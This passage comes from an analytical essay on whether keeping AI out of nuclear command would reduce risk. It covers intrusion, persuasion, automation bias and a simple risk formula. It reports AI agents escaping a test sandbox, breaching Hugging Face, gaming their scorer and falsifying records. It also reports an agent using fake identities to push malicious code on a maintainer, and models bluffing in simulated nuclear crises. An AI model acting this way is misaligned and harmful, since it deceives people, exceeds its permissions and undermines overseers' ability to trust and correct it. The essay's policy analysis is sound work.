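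Singer says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. This is plausible, but their judgement depends on the information they receive. A president choosing a judge can read the candidate's opinions, hold interviews and wait a month, whereas a president responding to a reported missile attack has only the warning system to go on. The president could reject all of an AI's advice and still order a strike because the AI had merged the sensor data incorrectly. Self-confidence would not prevent this mistake, and might make the president less likely to ask how the warning was produced.

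Shanahan lists several ways such errors could reach a leader even if the leader keeps the decision. A mistake by one model inside nuclear command could spread through others connected to it. The output of AI used in surveillance, conventional weapons or ordinary government work could also feed into nuclear planning unnoticed. AI agents could behave in ways that are hard to predict or control. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

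The case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983, helps show when a supporting system matters. As the World Economic Forum (2018) retells it, his screen showed five American missiles approaching, but technicians could not find them on radar or through telescopes. He also wondered why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He reported the warning as a false alarm. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast uses the case to argue against using AI to help the president decide faster.

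Petrov's case also supports Singer, since a human refused to accept the machine's report. But Petrov had separate evidence to compare with the warning, and enough time to ask for it. If software had combined the satellite and radar data into a single confident assessment, he would have had only his doubt about the number of missiles to go on. An AI that gave him another independent source would have strengthened his position. The effect of a supporting system therefore depends heavily on whether it adds a check or replaces one, and the promise to keep the launch decision human allows both.

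Direct evidence on the dispute is hard to get. Shanahan thinks no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises are crucial but not enough. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing people and AI together rather than testing the model alone. An exercise could give two groups of officers the same simulated crisis, one with an AI assessment that contained a deliberate error and one without it. If both groups recommended the same action nearly every time, Singer's confidence in human judgement would look justified. If the error often changed the recommendation, a rule that protected only the final order would leave much of what determines that order unprotected.

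## Whether an AI could break into nuclear command from outside

Errors in a warning or planning system could come from an intruder as well as from software that a government chose to install. The intruder might be a hostile state using AI tools or an AI acting for itself, and the system it attacked might contain no AI. Keeping the launch decision with a leader would not protect against this, because the leader would be relying on information that the intruder had altered.

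### What an intruder could try to do

An intruder could try to cause a launch directly, make a warning system report an attack that is not happening, or cut communications so that a government fears losing its forces.

An intruder would find it hardest to cause a launch. In the American system, the intruder would have to produce an order that the crews accept as genuine. Controlling the network that carries orders would not be enough, because the message must contain codes that match those in the crews' safes. An intruder who had the right codes would face fewer obstacles, since the crews check only that an order is authentic. Senior officers might notice that no conference had preceded the order, but perhaps too late to stop the first missiles.

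An intruder who fakes a warning of attack doesn't need launch codes, since leaders who believe the warning will give a genuine order themselves. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, a research sketch by Oliver Guest, describes how a state or terrorist group might use a false warning to start a "catalytic" war between two other countries. Ideally, the intruder would make satellites and radars report the same imaginary missiles, or corrupt the software that merges their data. But a president might have to decide before the radars could confirm anything, so a false satellite report might be enough. Guest adds that leaders who already fear an attack may not be reassured when the warning system shows no missiles. They might suspect that someone has hacked it to hide a real attack, which could make them more likely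 to order one of their own.

Cutting communications undermines a government's confidence in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If a president lost contact with the missile fields during a crisis, advisers might conclude that an enemy was about to strike and urge a launch while some links still worked. Guest points out that leaders only have to believe their forces are vulnerable for this pressure to arise. Actually disarming the United States this way would be much harder. Shanahan notes that the national command system relies on ground, airborne, maritime, space and cyber systems, so an intruder who silenced one would leave others working. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that even an attack on leaders and communications would prevent decisions for only minutes or hours.

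A false warning and a communications failure could reinforce each other, as a rough calculation shows. Let *p* be a leader's estimate of the chance that an attack is under way, and *r* the chance that the country could still retaliate if the leader waited and the attack was real. If the leader thinks a mistaken launch is exactly as bad as losing the ability to retaliate, launching looks better when *p*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/(2 − *r*). The leader would have to be 99% sure of the attack if *r* were 99%, but only 67% sure if *r* were 50%. Most leaders would presumably regard a mistaken launch as far worse, which raises both thresholds, but a lower *r* still makes launching more tempting. Because a false warning raises *p* and a communications failure lowers *r*, an intruder who caused both could bring about a launch without access to any weapon.

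Guest guessed that non-transformative AI makes nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely. He attributed roughly 45% of the increase to weaker second-strike capability, 30% to delegating launch authority and 20% to worse information. These categories are broader than hacking, since they also include fabricated media and drones that find hidden missiles. The numbers are one researcher's opinion, based mostly on reading he did in early 2022, and no formal model supports them.

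### Old weapons, isolated networks and hidden submarines

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that even very advanced AI could easily disable a nuclear arsenal. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They point out that nuclear explosives date from the 1940s and that the first ones contained no computing equipment. Missiles use microprocessors for guidance but could work with technology from the 1950s. The weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. Many American warheads are on submarines, which would be hard to find even with better sensors because physics limits how well signals such as engine noise travel through churning seawater.

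This argument is convincing for the weapons but less so for the systems around them. Goldstein and Salib concede that AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. Warning systems also have to be networked, because their sensors are in orbit or at distant radar sites while the people who assess the data are in command centres. A president who believed a false warning could order a launch even if the missiles themselves could not be hacked.

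Isolating these networks from the internet helps, but they still need updates and spare parts. Industrial plants face a similar problem. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, about operational technology (OT), the computers that run machinery. Of the respondents, 24% named removable media such as USB drives as a way for attackers to get in, up from 15%, and 30% named compromised suppliers, up from 21%. A nuclear command would presumably vet its suppliers more carefully than a factory does, but it would still need them.

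Old equipment has few functions and connections, and some of it may be too primitive to hack, but it can also be difficult to monitor or repair. Michael Hoffman argues in the SANS report that, because of AI-enabled scanning, defenders can no longer assume attackers will overlook an obscure device. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them effectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Age is therefore a good defence mainly for equipment that is also isolated.

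Codes protect against forged orders but do not help a president recognise a false alarm. The encryption around them may also weaken. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency called discoveries by AI companies and possible advances in quantum computing a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The warning concerned digital security in general. An intruder who could read encrypted traffic would still need codes matching those in the crews' safes to forge an order, but might not need them to alter a sensor report.

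Submarines are the hardest forces to disarm by cutting communications. British captains carry letters with orders on what to do after a nuclear strike, so they could retaliate without hearing from London. But a captain would first have to conclude that Britain had suffered such a strike, and a long silence from home would presumably be part of the evidence. An intruder who cut the link could cause that silence, though it probably wouldn't be enough to convince a careful captain.

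### What modernisation may change

The United States is replacing much of this equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and the Climb to Modernize NC3* (2026) notes that scholars and policymakers have paid less attention to this work than to new delivery systems, such as missiles and submarines. Modern equipment is easier to patch and monitor, but it will probably contain more software and more connections. The Pentagon's plan to connect command across the armed forces would bring NC3 closer to networks that many more people use. Major General Neuman wants AI to route launch orders. That AI would be a target, because an intruder who controlled it could delay an order even if they couldn't forge one.

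Fear of intrusion could also lead governments to remove people from the launch process. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to harden their arsenals. The United States might give launch authority to more people, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Other states might build dead hands, which launch automatically unless they receive a coded signal at regular intervals. An intruder who cut communications would then block the signal and cause a launch directly, without a forged order or a decision by frightened leaders.

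Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous. A rule against automatic launch would at least discourage governments from making it this easy for an intruder. But the rule would have to cover simple automation as well as AI, since a dead hand can run on a few fixed instructions.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Some of the most detailed public evidence on AI's hacking ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a small company network with weak defences. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude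 Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it averaged 22, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Nobody defended the network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also failed on a second range built around industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so this test revealed little about its ability to attack machinery. A later version cleared both ranges, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

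The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from a security company. The range simulates a firm that does sensitive research and has separate zones for office work, management and research. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the researchers planted no route to compromise. The models had to gain administrative control of the research zone without instructions on how to do it. Mathur gives the number of successful runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

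| Cyber range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one run that an unrelated fault cut short |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to the same article, the institute cautioned that the researchers had disabled the models' safeguards, the network lacked recent security updates, and no security team responded to the attack. Haigh warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The institute still called its findings "a floor,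 not a ceiling" because it had seen the models do original security research and suspected they could do more, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The most important caveat for nuclear command is that the institute gave the models a connection to the network. An isolated command network is supposed to prevent an intruder from getting such a connection. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than the institute had intended, though without login details. The institute's other caveat, that most companies use cloud services while Zero Energy had none, probably matters less here, since a military command network might not use them either.

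Attacks outside the laboratory have so far looked less original. International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but said they exploited known weaknesses and gave attackers no capabilities beyond those of ordinary attacks. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This could still matter to a nuclear command if attackers probed its suppliers constantly and needed to succeed only once.

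### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked a real company. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had disabled some of their safeguards. It ran the agents in a "sandbox" intended to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through a shared internal service. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

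OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, including staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for ways to trick the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and METR's explanation does not depend on the agents wanting power. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

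OpenAI was slow to recognise the breach. A monitoring tool flagged earlier activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not have to stop. The company detected further suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and linked it to the breach the next day. The agents had also learned to falsify parts of their records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In a nuclear crisis, a government might have only minutes or hours to work out who had entered its network, and false records could lead it to blame the wrong country.

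METR's account is limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI, lacked records of some of the activity, and relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable to analyse the transcripts. The breach was easier than an attack on a well-guarded network, because the agents that carried it out found login details that users had left exposed online. The breach therefore shows that AI agents can cross a boundary their operators trusted, but not that they could cross the boundaries around nuclear command.

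None of these tests and incidents targeted a nuclear system. Outsiders do not know exactly how nuclear networks connect, what software they run or how quickly their operators would notice an intruder. Governments may have run secret tests with advanced AI, but the public evidence does not support a numerical estimate of the chance that an AI could get in. It does, however, give more reason to distrust a defence that depends on skilled attackers being rare.

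### Whether exclusion leaves less to attack

A norm against putting AI in nuclear command does not stop an intruder, who has not agreed to it and may not need any AI inside the target. But the norm could affect whether the intruder finds an AI system there. In *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Reiner separately discusses AI's growing ability to attack networks and the risks of integrating AI into NC3. The two problems overlap if an attacker subverts an AI system that a government has installed.

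A model depends on training data, updates and usually outside suppliers, and an attacker could try to corrupt any of them. Industrial companies have already had trouble tracking what their AI systems can reach. In the SANS survey, 26% of operational AI deployments could send data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. The report found that no single party documents whether the AI platform, cloud host and automation equipment together allow this. Nuclear engineers ought to know their systems better, but they would still have to work out what a model could reach whenever someone added one or connected an existing one to something new.

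AI could also concentrate risk in one place. Suppose officers compare separate satellite and radar reports, and an intruder has an independent 5% chance of corrupting each. Both reports would then be false in only 0.25% of cases. If the officers instead rely on a model that merges the reports, and the intruder has a 2% chance of corrupting the model, the total risk rises to about 2.2%, even though the model is harder to corrupt than either report. The difference would be smaller in the United States, where an automated system already merges the sensor data. Replacing that system with a model would add to the danger if the model were easier to corrupt, or if officers stopped looking at the separate reports.

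An AI installed in nuclear command might choose to help an intruder. OpenAI's agents noticed traces of one another in a shared service and began to cooperate, partly because many of them had the same problem. An AI outside nuclear command might also cooperate with one inside it if they shared an aim, whereas an intruder would have to subvert ordinary software. This danger is speculative, but keeping AI out of nuclear command would remove it completely.

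The main counterargument is that defenders need AI too. Guest notes that countries could use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, which would lower the risk of nuclear war if it made their weapons more secure. Only 18% of the SANS respondents were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. An exclusion norm could allow engineers to use AI on a copy of the command software outside NC3 and then install the repairs themselves. This would provide much of the benefit, but not an AI that watched the live network and reacted as fast as the intruders acted. The US Air Force's nuclear units have not settled the matter. In Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability*, they published a research question about the opportunities and risks of AI in nuclear command, and where else AI could be used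 safely if it should be kept out.

A broader exclusion of AI would therefore leave an intruder fewer targets. A rule that covers only the launch decision would allow AI in warning, planning and the routing of orders, where a corrupted model could do the most to mislead a leader or delay a command. A rule that also covered those functions would remove these models as targets, but an AI could still attack the ordinary software, communication links and suppliers.

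## Whether an AI could persuade or deceive the people who decide

An AI that never entered a military network could still influence the people who use that network. A president would decide whether to order a nuclear strike based on beliefs about what an enemy is doing, which come from reports, advisers and screens. An AI that changed those beliefs could change the decision, even if the president kept every legal power and the officers followed every rule. Convincing a frightened leader that an attack was coming, or that waiting was more dangerous than acting, would be enough, even if nobody wanted a nuclear war.

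An AI could persuade or deceive the people who decide on nuclear use without being part of an official system. It could plant false evidence from outside the government, or advise a leader or aide who consults it informally. An AI inside an official system could select the information that reaches the leader. In all these cases, a human still makes the decision. A hostile state could use the same methods with an obedient AI.

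### A false news story about Israel and Pakistan

In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent ground troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, took the story seriously and warned on Twitter on 23 December that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter that the story was false.

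The forgery was crude, but it drew a public nuclear warning from a minister of a nuclear-armed state. It attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left office that May, so a quick search would have exposed it. Nothing suggests that AI helped to write it, and it did not need an AI in either country's nuclear command to reach the minister.

Several things kept the warning from having serious consequences. Asif had only posted a message, and he could not have ordered a launch alone, because in Pakistan a collective body led by the prime minister makes that decision. The supposed threat depended on Pakistan sending troops to Syria, so there was time to check the story before acting. Pakistan and Israel were not at war, and Israel had good reason to deny the story quickly.

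Most of these protections would be weaker in a real crisis. If India and Pakistan were already firing missiles at each other, a forged statement from Delhi would arrive among genuine threats, and Pakistani leaders might dismiss India's denial as a trick. An AI could also add things the 2016 hoax lacked, such as a convincing video, apparent confirmation from several unrelated accounts, and fake denials that make the real one hard to identify.

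Singer writes in AI Frontiers that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. But a leader risks little by sharing a false image and has strong reasons to ask for more evidence when considering a nuclear strike. A forgery would have to survive some checking or arrive when there was no time to check.

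### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a particular person into approving something dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. Scientific American reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers, created false online identities and pressed one of them to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

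The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. According to *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026), the testers had given the agents internet access and disabled their standard safety classifiers to see how they behaved with few restrictions. The institute was also unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. If the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a person.

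The refusal is encouraging, but the maintainer could inspect the code and lost little by saying no. A president told that missiles are on the way has to rely on other people's evidence, and waiting may mean losing the chance to retaliate. American launch authority depends on one person's judgement, and Mitchell writes that the incident led security specialists to warn about approval processes of that kind.

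An agent that attacks software can try another maintainer if one refuses to help. If each maintainer had an independent 5% chance of giving in, an agent that approached 50 of them would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>) of succeeding at least once. But there is only one president, and a failed attempt could put everyone in the command system on guard.

### A chatbot as an unofficial adviser

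Suppose an aide has an hour to write a memo on whether a rival's troop movements are an exercise or preparation for war. The aide asks a commercial chatbot, finds its analysis convincing and repeats it in the memo. The president reads the memo and agrees.

Even if Singer is right that leaders would not follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, an AI might still persuade them, because a leader who finds its argument convincing is following their own judgement.

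*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence on how well AI persuades. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured each effect against a chat about something non-political.

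| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

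The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

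In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

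A leader who acted the same day would have no time for the effect to fade. The length of the conversations is a more serious limit, because the median was 14 minutes and a president might have less than ten minutes to respond to a missile warning. A chatbot would have more opportunity to influence earlier, slower decisions, such as whether to move forces or raise the alert level. A leader who insisted on short answers might remove much of the chatbot's advantage, but the experiments did not test official briefings.

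Advisers make a head of state harder to persuade. Participants in the experiments talked to one stranger at a time, whereas a president would normally hear from several people who might contradict the chatbot and each other. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom an audience already knows and trusts. The advantage was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

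A leader's advisers might have consulted the same chatbot, so that their agreement looked like independent confirmation even though it came from one source. A leader who used the chatbot every day might come to trust it, and it might learn which arguments persuaded that leader. The evidence on tailored messages is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects.

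The experiments also involved much lower stakes than ordering a nuclear strike, such as giving away a few pence or changing one's mind about a policy. A shift of a few points would not move a leader who firmly opposed a strike, but it could matter if the leader was close to undecided. Among participants who had initially opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

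### Software that selects the evidence

Decision-support software can mislead a leader using only true statements. Suppose a president thinks there is a 1% chance that a rival is preparing an attack, and ten accurate, independent reports arrive. Five describe things that are twice as likely if an attack is coming, and the other five describe things that are half as likely. The reports cancel out, so the estimate should stay at 1%. If the software shows only the five alarming reports, the odds increase 32-fold (2<sup>5</sup>) and the estimate rises to about 24%.

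All five reports are true, so checking each one would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to look at what the software left out. A misaligned AI might select reports this way on purpose, but a faulty program that ranked alarming reports as more relevant would have the same effect.

Software can also influence which options a leader considers. The Arms Control Association describes a crisis in which one nuclear power plans limited strikes on another's conventional forces. Military staff would normally check whether a target also serves the enemy's nuclear command. Poorly trained planning software might give this too little weight and recommend such a target. The leader would consider the strike conventional, but the enemy might see it as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

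The order of the options may matter too. Singer writes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that during the Cuban Missile Crisis many of the most dangerous American options came up in the early days and were later rejected. An AI that drafted the first list could therefore strongly influence a decision that had to be made in minutes.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries accepted advice from a machine. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

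People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation, but they switched more often than that when the advice contradicted them. With only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time will disagree with a person's first answer in about half the rounds, however skilled the person is. If people rarely abandoned an answer that the advice supported, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

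Participants switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but more often for an AI when the adviser was described as still in training. The predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most, which may mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

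Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification because fairly junior personnel do it, rather than White House officials, so their findings are more relevant to a warning crew than to a president. Participants also had nothing to lose by being wrong, and the main results measure how often people switched answers, not how often switching was a mistake.

Deferring to automated systems can be deadly. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that American Patriot air-defence systems shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. Messmer warns that people overseeing an AI in nuclear command might not have enough time or information to challenge it, though she also thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more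 time.

### Deception in simulated nuclear crises

A model's ability to deceive also matters, because an adviser with its own aims would have to hide them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model declared an intended action and separately chose its actual one. Payne measured deception by the difference between the two.

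When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its declarations 84% of the time. At higher levels of escalation, its actions went further than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. Gemini's actions matched its declarations only half the time overall. Payne concludes that Claude built trust and then exploited it, and that the models attempted deception without explicit instructions.

Some of his examples are less convincing than the figures. He quotes Claude as acknowledging its strategy, but in the quoted passage Claude writes that it is going further than it expects its opponent to go, not further than it had announced. He also says GPT-5.2 exploited a reputation for restraint to launch a surprise nuclear attack. But in that turn GPT-5.2 chose the same level of nuclear force it had declared, and one of the game's random accidents escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

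The game also encouraged bluffing. It let models declare one thing and do another, and it described one of the leaders as cunning and unpredictable. The models deceived a rival on behalf of the state they played. The simulation did not test whether an AI would mislead its own president, which is quite different, and it gave no model aims beyond its role. It does show that these models could plan a bluff and consider how a rival would interpret it, which an AI with its own aims would also need to do.

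News coverage focused on a 95% figure, which Payne uses for two different results. In 95% of the games (20 of 21), both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations. The paper also reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) put the first result in its headline, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) emphasised the second. Both figures are shares of games, not of individual decisions, and neither measures deception.

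### What each version of the norm forbids

| Version of the exclusion norm | False evidence from outside | A chatbot consulted informally | Official software that selects information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides on nuclear use (Biden–Xi statement, 2024) | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Executing the president's decision requires human actions (section 1638) | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
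| Humans control and take part in critical steps that inform or execute the decision (three-power statement, 2022) | Not forbidden | Allowed if humans stay in control of any critical step | Allowed if humans stay in control of any critical step |
| Humans control and oversee NC3 (resolution 80/23) | Not forbidden | Restricted only if the chatbot counts as part of NC3 | Allowed under human control and oversight |
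| No AI anywhere in NC3 | Not forbidden | Forbidden only if the rule covers what leaders and aides use | Forbidden |

No version of this safeguard keeps out false evidence that originates outside nuclear command, so even a state with no AI in its command would have to rely on its analysts to recognise a forgery.

Official software is easier to restrict, but only a complete ban would keep AI out of selecting information. Under the broader existing commitments, much depends on what the people who control or oversee the software do. The Arms Control Association notes that keeping a human in the loop has historically meant that a person verifies and analyses the information from the command system, as well as making the launch decision. An officer who did this could notice that reports were missing, while one who only approved the software's summary probably would not.

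Like Kimball, the association wants early warning kept separate from launch authority, with a person translating the output of one system into input for the other. This would not help if that person believed a false alarm.

Informal use is the hardest to control. A government can keep chatbots out of a command centre, but an aide could still use one at home the night before a meeting and present its argument from memory. In the United States, enforcing a ban would mean monitoring how the president and every senior adviser prepared for a decision, and the president would have to agree to the monitoring.

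## How much risk the norm removes, and proposals to cover the rest

A forged video or an aide's chatbot can influence a nuclear decision even if a government has kept AI out of its command system, and an AI might take power without involving nuclear weapons at all. How much an exclusion norm helps therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from AI inside the command system. Nobody has measured this, but a simple formula shows which assumptions matter most.

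### An estimate with invented numbers

The formula divides the risk of losing control of AI by the route it takes:

- *s* is the share of the risk that runs through formal integration, where a government puts an AI into nuclear command.
- *e* is the fraction of that share that the norm prevents.
- *b* is the share that runs through bypass routes into nuclear command, such as hacking a warning network or deceiving a president.
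- *d* is the fraction of *b* that the norm prevents by leaving intruders fewer AI systems to subvert.

The norm then removes *s*·*e* + *b*·*d* of the whole risk.

Suppose *s* is 5%, *e* is 50%, *b* is 10% and *d* is 20%. The norm removes 2.5% of the risk by limiting formal integration and another 2% by making nuclear command harder to subvert, for a total of 4.5%. It does not affect the 85% that never passes through nuclear command. If the chance of losing control of AI over some period were 10%, the norm would lower it to 9.55%.

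These numbers are illustrative, and there is no experimental or historical data to base better ones on. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) says the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons are certain and comparatively well understood, while those of AI are uncertain and changing. Estimating *s* or *b* would require knowledge of both kinds of risk.

*e* is easy to overestimate, because an AI kept out of nuclear command may do the same damage another way. If the norm stopped two thirds of the dangerous integrations, but a quarter of the disasters it blocked happened anyway by another route, *e* would be 2/3 × 3/4, or 50%.

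Changing only *s* and *e* is enough to reproduce the main positions in the dispute.

| Position | *s* | *e* | *s*·*e* | Total removed if *b*·*d* stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| An AI seeking power would take another route | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Leaders would never delegate the decision | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% | 2.25% |
| People delegate gradually, and the norm covers only the launch decision | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
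| People delegate gradually, and governments obey a norm covering all of NC3 | 30% | 70% | 21% | 23% |

Critics who expect an AI to change its plans argue for a low *e*, while Singer's view that leaders will keep the decision for themselves implies a low *s*. Both conclude that the norm achieves little, but news that a government had automated part of its launch procedure would undermine only Singer's position.

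The case for a high *s* rests on gradual delegation. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, describes this as a process in which people keep the authority to decide but drift into supervising. A promise about the launch decision would allow that drift, so *e* is only 5% in the fourth row. Even the 3.5% total in that row is generous, because a rule that leaves AI in warning and planning also leaves it there for an intruder to subvert. If *d* were zero, the total would be 1.5%.

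The 23% in the last row depends on an *s* of 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the usual accounts of gradual disempowerment, where nuclear command plays only a small part.

The norm can remove at most *s* + *b* of the danger, whatever *e* and *d* are. In the starting example, that is 15%. Someone who thinks very little of the danger passes through nuclear command can therefore dismiss the norm as a defence against uncontrolled AI without knowing how well governments would obey it. But the formula does not count nuclear wars that begin with an ordinary error, and preventing those would be a separate benefit.

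### What the norm could cost

A promise about nuclear weapons could make governments and voters feel safer than they are. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that promises to keep a human in the loop, or to exclude certain kinds of advanced AI, "create a false sense of security". In the starting example, the norm leaves 95.5% of the risk. If governments relaxed their other precautions and this remaining risk grew by just 4.7%, the increase would cancel the norm's benefit. Nobody has shown that such promises have had this effect, and they might instead make governments more willing to accept further limits.

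The norm also takes diplomatic effort, though how much depends on its scope. Biden and Xi could promise human control over nuclear use in one sentence. A rule on all the software in nuclear command would need definitions, technical meetings and probably inspections, and this work might displace talks on AI itself. Such displacement seems more likely in China, where the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In Washington, several agencies share responsibility for AI and national security.

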